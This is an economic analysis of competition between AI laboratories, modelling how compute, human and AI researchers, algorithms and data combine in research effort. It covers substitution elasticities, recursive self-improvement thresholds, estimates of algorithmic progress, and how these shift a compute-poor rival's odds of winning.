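This argument rests on judgement about an extreme case that nobody has observed, and the result depends heavily on the weights. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 32 with equal weights, 13 if compute has a weight of 0.6, and 6 if it has a weight of 0.7. Someone who shares Davidson's view that the ceiling is at least 30, but takes compute's weight from the Chinese companies' budgets, would need a σ above 0.9.

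The next table shows what the competing values would mean for a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute, using the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| σ | Basis | Ceiling on research effort with fixed compute | Researchers needed to match a rival with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | no increase possible | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 3.3 times | 730 times as many |
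| 0.83 | Low end of Davidson's range | 13 times | 56 times |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, different compute prices | 71 times | 42 times |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | none | 32 times |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, main estimate | none | 17 times |

No laboratory could hire 730 times as many researchers as its rival, and even 17 times is hardly realistic. At any of these values of σ, it is therefore close to impossible to offset a tenfold compute gap just by hiring human researchers. The choice of σ matters even less for small differences. If a laboratory doubles its researchers from the starting mix, its research effort rises by 29 percent at σ = 0.7, 32 percent at σ = 1 and 37 percent at σ = 2.58. The gain would be much different only if σ were close to zero.

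Davidson gives other reasons to doubt the comparison with manufacturing. Economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and such data are weak evidence about the effect of a millionfold increase in researchers. This objection matters less in a contest between two laboratories, because their staffs and computing resources differ by much less. The estimates also measure the number of workers but not their ability. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that replacing every median researcher with one as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold. If so, a laboratory short of compute could gain more from better researchers than from more researchers.

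Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because additional workers have too little equipment at first, but firms eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. A laboratory that loses access to chips may therefore do badly in the first year and recover some of its pace later, as its researchers learn to work with less. Davidson adds that AI research has several routes to progress, some of which need few large experiments, and that a laboratory can concentrate on those that suit its resources.

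Davidson also objects that the scarce input is experiments, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A critic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the newest models count. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have partly made up for the fall in large experiments.

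### Adding time to the CES formula

A CES formula describes how today's inputs combine into today's research effort. It leaves out the way earlier discoveries change the value of the inputs, and that omission is one reason to look beyond it. Growth models in the tradition of Jones include this effect by tracking a stock of ideas. The simplest versions multiply compute, labour and the existing stock, each with its own exponent, but a CES composite can also go inside such a model. Whitfill and Wu do this with the equation

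dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ,

where A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, F is composite effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ governs how past progress affects the next discovery. If it is below one, each further proportional improvement takes more effort. The exponent λ, at most one, allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.7, for example, doubling both compute and researchers makes algorithms improve only 1.62 times as fast. If the odds of winning depend on the speed of progress, the decisiveness of composite effort is then 0.7 times what it would be without duplication.

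The stock of ideas can also change how much a compute gap matters. With σ = 0.7, r = 1 and equal staffs, a laboratory whose rival has ten times its compute has a 25 percent chance of winning. If better algorithms let both laboratories run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, the gap stays tenfold but compute becomes less scarce, and the weaker laboratory's chance rises to 36 percent. At σ = 1, its chance would be 20 percent with or without the better algorithms. The gain at σ = 0.7 disappears if experiments have to grow in step with models. An estimate of σ from a single year would not show whether experiments have to grow this way.

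### Experiments that could settle it

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ but do not describe a design. One suitable trial would randomly assign each research project a normal compute budget or a tenth of it, and a normal team or one twice as large. Researchers could then measure how far each team reduces the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Comparing how much the extra people achieve under each compute budget would be informative about σ.

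| σ | Gain from doubling the team, normal compute | Gain from doubling the team, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 13% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2.58 | 37% | 71% |

The four values would be hard to distinguish with a normal budget, since research projects vary widely in how well they turn out, but the differences are much larger under a tight budget. Running the trial once for a month and once for a year would also test Jones's idea, which implies that σ should be higher in the longer version. Teams would have to keep their findings private until the end, or the findings of well-equipped teams would help the others.

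Another trial could copy the logic of the regression. A laboratory would give each team a budget to divide between chips and staff time, and vary the price of chips at random. If halving the price led teams to use 1.4 times as many chips per person, σ would be about 0.5. If the ratio doubled, σ would be 1, and if it rose sixfold, σ would be about 2.6. Randomizing prices would separate the effect of cheaper chips from that of richer investors. But the result would depend on what team leaders believe about substitution, and they may be wrong.

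Neither trial would show whether experiments have to grow with the frontier. To test that, a laboratory would need to randomise the size of the model used for the final test of each team's methods. Some teams would target a small model and others one that takes ten times the compute to train, with the same staff and experiment budget. The larger target should make little difference if the research input is raw compute, but should set teams back as much as losing nine tenths of their experiment budget if the input is frontier experiments. This would be the most expensive of the three trials because of the final runs at the larger size, and probably only a leading laboratory could afford it.

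## When compute does the researchers' work

AI systems now do part of the research in AI laboratories, using compute. In the examples so far, compute and researchers had separate prices, so a rival that paid more for chips could make up some of its disadvantage by hiring people cheaply. As AI takes over more of the research, the price of chips becomes a larger part of the cost of research labour, and hiring people cheaply helps less.

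### Labour bought with chips

Let a laboratory employ H human researchers and spend K dollars a year on compute for AI researchers. If one unit of compute costs c dollars a year and does the work of A human researchers, the laboratory's total research labour is

L = H + A·K/c.

If a unit of compute costs $50,000 a year and does a tenth of a researcher's work, an AI that does the work of one researcher costs $500,000 a year. A laboratory with 100 human researchers that spends $10 million a year on such AIs has the labour of 120 researchers.

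The equation treats people and AI as perfect substitutes, so a laboratory buys whichever is cheaper, though it still needs separate compute for experiments. In the earlier example, r = 1, the prize is $100 billion, and the weights are 0.6 for experimental compute and 0.4 for labour. Suppose rival 2 pays ten times as much as rival 1 for compute. If people do the research and cost both rivals the same, the odds against rival 2 are 10^0.6, or about 4 to 1. If AI does all of it, rival 2 pays ten times as much for both inputs, so the decisiveness of compute rises from 0.6 to 1 and the odds become 10^0.6 × 10^0.4, or 10 to 1. Each rival's spending falls from $16.0 billion to $8.3 billion because the contest is more lopsided, and the amount rival 2 keeps on average falls from $4.0 billion to $0.8 billion.

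The odds worsen gradually, because rival 1 switches to AI researchers long before they are worth buying at rival 2's prices.

| Cost of an AI researcher to rival 1 | Rival 1's researchers | Rival 2's researchers | Odds against rival 2 | Rival 2's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a salary | people | people | 4.0 to 1 | 20% |
| Half a salary | AI | people | 5.3 to 1 | 16% |
| A fifth of a salary | AI | people | 7.6 to 1 | 12% |
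| Less than a tenth of a salary | AI | AI | 10 to 1 | 9% |

Once both rivals have switched, better AI researchers don't change the odds if both get them. If only rival 1's AI improves, doing twice as much work per unit of compute as before, the odds rise to 13 to 1.

If AI systems do all the research, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) also stops affecting each laboratory's chance of winning, although it made a large difference when both had equal human staffs. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute then has a tenth as much of both inputs, so its chance is 9 percent whatever the value of σ.

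### Tasks that only people can do

Models that simply add AI labour to human labour assume that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli (2026) instead assumes, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, that AI can do only a share α of research tasks. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of labour on some of them slows research as a whole.

Write X for the AI labour A·K/c, measured in human researchers. If α is at least X/(H + X), the laboratory can spread its people and AI evenly over the tasks, and research labour is H + X, as before. If α is lower, AI labour crowds into the tasks it can do, and research labour is only

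[α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ)·H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Even unlimited AI labour cannot raise this above H·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The next table adds this labour to the contest. Both rivals have equal human staff. Rival 1's AI labour is worth 90 times that staff and rival 2's is worth 9 times. Rival 1 also has ten times as much experimental compute. The middle columns give research labour as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

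| Share of tasks AI can do | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour | Odds against rival 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 80% | 31 | 9.2 | 62 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 64 | 10 | 366 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 91 | 10 | none | 9.6 to 1 |

When AI can do half the tasks, rival 1's tenfold lead in AI labour gives it only 29 percent more research labour, because both rivals are held back by the tasks that only people can do. The ceiling on research labour is proportional to the human staff, so rival 2 would gain more from doubling its staff than from increasing its AI labour tenfold. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, rival 2 would gain more from the tenfold increase in AI labour, but only while it can still get the chips. The odds therefore jump from 4 to 10 only if AI does nearly all of the work.

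### When AI improves its successors

Better AI can also speed up the research that produces the next AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether this loop could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They combine human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers into one quantity, which they call the R&D effort aggregator. It plays the same role as composite effort, and they calculate its growth as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of research spending.

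Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds one:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency here means how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they put the growth of both efficiency and research effort at roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that a one percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

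The second elasticity must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. That would make algorithms 15 percent more efficient, which would add another point, and so on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15 percent more productive.

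The evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, so 9 percent is closer to an upper bound than an estimate. They also expect the effect to grow as models improve.

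The threshold is uncertain because cited estimates of algorithmic progress go up to tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, a tenfold rate would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the fourfold gain would be enough. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the evaluation organisation METR, would be only about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds.

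A second calculation uses spending. One more point of capability lets a given amount of compute do roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI research work. Multiplying this gain by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers shows how much total research effort rises. Even with a 30 percent gain, a laboratory would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No laboratory publishes that share, but it may be rising fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

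In a race, the loop matters even below the threshold because it magnifies existing leads. At 9 percent per point, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. Over the long run, the loop therefore raises an advantage in research inputs to the power 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. A laboratory with twice its rival's people, experimental compute and AI researchers would eventually have algorithms about five times as efficient, rather than twice as efficient without the loop. This assumes that both laboratories train models with the same amount of compute, expand their inputs at the same rate and use only their own discoveries and AI systems. A rival that can rent the leader's AI would fall less far behind.

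Tadepalli gives a different condition for an explosion. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies and the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for AI labour and 3.45 for the ceiling, but both 95 percent ranges, 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, include values below one, where the condition fails. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that vary all the estimates.

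AI labour grows more slowly than the ceiling in 80 percent of the simulations. Human-only tasks can therefore be a severe bottleneck at a given moment, but over time a shortage of AI labour is more likely to be the obstacle. More chips directly supply more AI labour, so the laboratory with more compute is better placed to overcome that shortage. The result depends on METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months, and on an assumption about how many research tasks are very long. It also leaves out limits on experimental compute, which could stop an explosion even if both conditions held.

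The even chance in Tadepalli's simulations is compatible with the shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues found. They ask whether the loop has been strong enough over the past two years, while Tadepalli asks whether it would become strong enough if current trends continued as AI took over more tasks.

### Has research sped up?

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people were still involved. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug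 its successors.

Both statements could be true. When ideas get harder to find, research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same rate of progress. AI could supply much of that growth, and so be a major factor, without making progress faster. More frequent releases could also divide the same progress into smaller steps. The October report is the better evidence on speed, because it was meant to assess speed, while Kavukcuoglu was describing causes.

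### Choosing experiments well

AI could also relieve a shortage of compute by wasting fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same one for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same budget and coding system, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard.

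Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this standard, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The AI would therefore be cheaper on tasks like these even for a laboratory that paid ten times as much for all its compute, as in the bottom row of the first table above.

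These are small tasks with quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The quality of the final results, ignoring compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in any of the human ones.

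The benchmark also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TastyBench*, a benchmark from December 2025, calls this "strategic taste", as opposed to the "tactical taste" of choosing how to solve a problem. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *TASTE* test, in which models did worse than human researchers at choosing between two proposals for AI safety research. But the researchers agreed with each other more than chance would predict only after discussing their judgements, and the models had no such discussion, so the comparison is weak evidence of a lasting human advantage.

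### Who gains from better experiments

If better choices let a laboratory learn 2.3 times as much from the same chips, its experimental compute is in effect 2.3 times as large. With a weight of 0.6 on experimental compute, this multiplies composite effort by 1.65. In the earlier example, two laboratories have equal human staffs, but one has ten times the other's compute.

| Who has the better AI | Odds against the laboratory with less compute |
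|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 to 1 |
| Only the one with less compute | 2.4 to 1 |
| Only the one with more compute | 6.6 to 1 |
| Both | 4.0 to 1 |

The result in the last row depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. If compute and researchers are complements, an improvement shared by both laboratories helps the one with less compute, just as better algorithms do. At σ = 0.7, its chance of winning rises from 25 to 29 percent. If AI also replaces the researchers, the laboratory with less compute no longer benefits, because its chance of winning is then 9 percent however well both laboratories choose their experiments.

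Anyone who can pay for Opus 5.5 can use it, so part of the improvement is shared. A developer can still keep its newest model to itself for a time, and a developer with more compute is more likely to have the best one. Laboratories that run large experiments may also gain more from extra thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53 percent. On one chip, that gain was not worth the added cost, and the range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. But planning a run on ten thousand chips need not take much more thinking than planning a run on one, and the possible saving is far larger.

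The multiplier measures time saved on the same chip. A multiplier of two means reaching the same result in half the time, which does not mean that half as many chips could reach it in the original time. Large laboratories run many experiments in parallel, and the benchmark does not test how well AI chooses a whole batch at once.

Better experiments could also strengthen the loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which does not count them separately. Jaffe and Sherburn find that efficiency doubles with every 4.6 points of capability, or about 15 percent per point, which is almost exactly the threshold for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose this rate applied to frontier research, AI directed every experiment, and 60 percent of the research budget went to experiments. If the other 40 percent all went to AI researchers, the loop would sustain itself as long as each point of capability made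 them at least 16 percent more productive, which is near the bottom of the estimated range of 15 to 30 percent. If half of that 40 percent still paid human salaries, even a 30 percent gain per point would not quite be enough.

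## Data and algorithms as inputs

A chip runs one job at a time and a researcher can work on only a few problems, but a laboratory can use a better training method on all its chips at once and again for every later model. Its algorithms are therefore a stock, built by past research, that multiplies what its other inputs achieve. Cunningham and colleagues measure this stock by algorithmic efficiency, A. In one of their examples, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

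### A productivity factor or an input

The simplest model puts algorithmic efficiency in front of the composite:

F = A · ∏ x_k^(a_k).

The decisiveness of algorithms is then r, whereas that of compute is r times its weight. At r = 1, a laboratory with algorithms twice as efficient as its rival's has odds of winning of 2 to 1. Twice the compute, at a weight of 0.6, gives odds of 1.52 to 1. If better algorithms only increase effective compute and don't make researchers more productive, the factor is A^0.6, and a twofold lead in either algorithms or compute gives the same odds.

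In this version of the model, the quality of algorithms, A, is fixed when the race begins, so neither side invests in it. A lead in algorithms has the same effect as paying a lower price for all the other inputs. With the usual prize of $100 billion, a twofold lead lowers each side's spending from $25 billion to $22.2 billion, because the contest is less even.

Alternatively, algorithms can have their own weight, as if laboratories bought them by the unit. With weights of 0.4 for compute, 0.3 for researchers and 0.3 for algorithms, equal rivals each spend $7.5 billion on algorithms. Each still spends $25 billion in total because r has not changed.

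A third version treats algorithms as a stock that laboratories inherit and then add to. Let A = A0 + θ·y, where A0 is the inherited stock, θ is a constant and y is spending on algorithm research, in addition to spending on the chips and staff that will use the new methods. Raising y by one percent raises A by less than one percent, because only part of the final stock is new. If the stock triples during the race, two thirds of it is new, and the decisiveness of the whole budget is 1.67 instead of 1.

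| Treatment of algorithms (r = 1, $ billion per rival) | Spent on algorithms | Spent on other inputs | Kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Input with a weight of 0.3 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 25.0 |
| Stock that grows 1.57-fold | 9.1 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Stock that triples | 16.7 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| Stock that grows tenfold | 22.5 | 25.0 | 2.5 |

In the last three rows, the part of the prize a rival keeps equals the cost of rebuilding its inherited algorithms. The faster the stock of algorithms grows, the less those inherited algorithms are worth and the more of the prize rivals spend on the race.

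The value of an early lead also depends on whether the model uses a fixed factor or a growing stock. Suppose the stock can grow, rival 1's stock triples, and rival 2 starts with half as much. Both keep buying research until another dollar adds only a dollar to the expected prize, and they reach that point at the same final stock. Rival 2 spends $4.2 billion more, and the odds are even. With a fixed factor, the same lead would give rival 1 odds of 2 to 1. Research takes time however much a laboratory spends, so the fixed factor is probably the better model for a race lasting months, and the growing stock is probably better for one lasting years. In either case, rival 2 could close the gap more cheaply by copying from the leader.

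If a better method works equally well at every scale and costs both rivals the same to discover, algorithms look like a good input for a laboratory that is short of chips. One percent more composite effort is worth the same to either rival, so the follower gains as much from the method as the leader, even if the leader runs it on ten times as many chips. However, there is evidence against both assumptions.

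### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of open training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations on small models and extrapolated the gains to the scale of 2023. The most widely cited figure, threefold a year, comes from Anson Ho and others' 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models.

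Those three estimates cover only pretraining. Others cover the "entire stack", including later stages such as reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold and another of tenfold. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts many benchmarks on one scale and finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

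The last column below shows how long a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would take to reach the leader's present level if its compute stayed the same and its algorithms improved at each rate.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time to make up a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale pretraining (Patel and Han) | 1.57-fold | 61 months |
| Pretraining extrapolated to 2023 scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold | 37 months |
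| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 (Ho and others) | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Entire stack, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Capability across many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Entire stack, higher estimate | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 (MIRI) | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

The catch-up figure is so high partly because of its starting point. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak algorithms. Almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The figure may describe how quickly others can match a leader that uses compute inefficiently, but it overstates progress at the frontier.

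Multiplying the gains from separate improvements also exaggerates progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes they tested on small models together saved a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their individual gains gives 21.7. Similarly, Patel and Han report a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes. These multiply to 44-fold, but the joint rate they report, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only 15-fold over the six years.

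Relaxing some assumptions could also change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The range of 3.5 to 10 is the most relevant to a race between leading laboratories, because these laboratories compete with finished models. It is also the less certain part of the evidence, since outsiders have had to guess how much compute most models since 2024 used.

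### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolate a 352-fold saving for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023. Training models on more text relative to their size saves another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

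On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold progress from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. In very small runs, they estimate that all the innovations together yielded a gain of less than 100-fold. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they had to extrapolate a long way, and a small error in the trend would change the 352 figure a great deal. The evidence that gains grow with scale is stronger than the evidence for how much they grow.

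Such gains make a lead in compute more decisive. Suppose one laboratory has ten times the other's compute, and both adopt a method that cuts the compute needed fourfold at the smaller laboratory's scale and eightfold at the larger one's. The larger laboratory's advantage in effective compute grows from tenfold to twentyfold. With a weight of 0.6 and r = 1, the odds against the smaller laboratory rise from 4:1 to 6:1.

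The smaller laboratory may also fail to notice a good method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change can look modest, or even harmful, in a small test and prove valuable in a large run. A laboratory that can run only small tests would discard the change.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect of scale on algorithmic gains is small over short periods. In an invented example, a company triples its training compute in a year and develops algorithms that reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3 at the new scale, but would have reduced it by only 2.5 at the old one. A rival whose compute was frozen would therefore get about three quarters of the benefit from the same algorithms. Davidson is asking whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips, but the comparison also applies to a contest.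 Leading laboratories differ in compute by much less than the millionfold ranges behind the historical figures, so one year's scale advantage is probably modest. It would grow if the compute gap kept widening.

Measured progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a technique that activates only part of a model for each piece of text. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. In a contest, the right comparison is with the algorithms the rival is using now, because a laboratory can improve greatly on the methods of 2017 without gaining on a competitor that has made the same improvements.

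### Smaller training runs, but not less compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, an amount that most Claude models released in 2026 did not reach.

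Yet Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. The two statements are consistent if compute is used to produce the algorithms. Suppose the stock of algorithms triples in a year, and experimental compute has a weight of 0.6 in the research that produces new ones. One percent more compute for every purpose then raises training compute by 1 percent and algorithmic efficiency by 0.4 percent, so effective training compute grows by 1.4 percent. A model that gave algorithms a separate weight and ignored where they came from would understate the decisiveness of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on a model in which investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. The model rules out an intelligence explosion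 from software alone.

Kaplan's figures also show how much an estimate based on pretraining can miss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 12 points lower. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference.

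*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Estimates of algorithmic progress that end in 2023 may therefore be too low for today. But the rate of algorithmic progress can't be read directly from the fall in loss, because more compute and better data also lower loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of capability have not accelerated to the same degree.

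### How data limits a model

The standard scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind published in 2022, describes how loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D:

loss = E + k/N^α + m/D^β.

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. Each of the other terms shrinks only as its own input grows. Hoffmann's group estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the size term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16. Training a model ten times larger on the same text would lower the loss by 0.05, and using ten times the text as well would bring the total reduction to 0.12. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have the whole data term. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, also find diminishing returns to data and model size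 in fine-tuning, where a company adapts an existing model to a task.

If both exponents were 0.3, the two terms together would behave like a CES composite with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77, so data and model size are complements, though not extreme ones. With equal weights and the same data on both sides, a model ten times larger gives a composite 2.6 times as large, and a model a hundred times larger gives one 4.8 times as large. However large the model, this ratio cannot exceed about 10. A shared shortage of data therefore partly protects the laboratory with less compute.

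A dataset, like an algorithm, is a stock that a laboratory can use repeatedly. Both rivals can use public web text, so it cancels out of the odds of winning even when it limits them both. The rivals differ in how well they select and clean that text, and in what data each has that the other cannot get.

Data selection seems to have mattered a great deal. In Patel and Han's experiments, moving from a collection of pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered scrapes of the whole web saved more than three times as much compute as six years of better model recipes. But their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and they caution that large models may benefit less from strict filtering. They also argue that the main achievement of model research was making very large runs possible, which their measure does not capture. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also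 credits data with most of the gains but sees signs that new architectures and optimisers have begun to contribute more.

### Buying data and making it

Laboratories now buy or build data that the web doesn't contain. Much of it consists of training environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of them. Quality matters as much as quantity, because intensive training can amplify a scoring mistake in a single environment.

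There are few figures on what this costs. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. That would be about 5 percent of the company's research and development spending at its early 2026 rate. If budget shares reflect weights, purchased data has a weight of roughly 0.05, and each of two equal rivals would spend $1.25 billion on it in the usual example. The reported figure is planned rather than actual spending, and it excludes the staff who prepare data and the chips that generate it. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided between people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

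A small weight on purchased data is consistent with Patel and Han's large gains, because those gains came from better use of text that anyone could download. A laboratory pays for such improvements through salaries and experiments.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, also shifts spending towards compute. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for compute, 0.3 for researchers and 0.2 for data. If a laboratory makes all its data on its own chips, the weight of compute is in effect 0.7. The odds against a rival that pays ten times as much per unit of compute then worsen from 3.2:1 to 5:1. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic data can replace new text, a question they consider crucial because nobody is producing another body of text as large as the internet.

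### Will data become the bottleneck?

The pessimistic case is that AI systems still need many examples to learn. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks developers have mainly given them wider and better data. If so, progress in each new field has to wait until someone collects examples from it. Curation also cannot keep improving the data forever, because most of the datasets Patel and Han studied are selections from the same archive of web pages.

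Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to gather. It concludes that such shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it. Ho and others argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each piece of data, in which case the effective value of D in the scaling law grows even when the amount of text does not. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, adds that improving a dataset largely involves trying variations and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do.

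The three Sonnet models are evidence against a general data bottleneck, because they improved by ten points with no fall in pretraining loss. But reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A data shortage is more likely to limit models' progress in fields such as management or laboratory science, where feedback is slow and examples are private. In those fields, the AI lab with more compute has more reason to buy exclusive data, because data is its scarcer input. With an elasticity of 0.77 and a tenfold lead in model size, it would spend about a third more on data than its rival.

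## Rivals that pay different prices for the same input

Two laboratories that value winning equally have equal budgets, even if one pays far more for its chips. The one with expensive chips falls behind because the same budget buys it less research. The elasticity of substitution σ determines how much less, and whether the laboratory spends a larger or smaller share of its budget on chips.

### Compute at ten times the price

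Take r = 1 and a prize of $100 billion. Rival 1 faces prices at which it spends 60 percent of its budget on compute and 40 percent on researchers, whatever σ is. Rival 2 pays the same for researchers but ten times as much for compute. Under the CES cost formula, the ratio of rival 2's cost per unit of composite effort to rival 1's is

u2/u1 = (0.6·10^(1−σ) + 0.4)^(1/(1−σ)).

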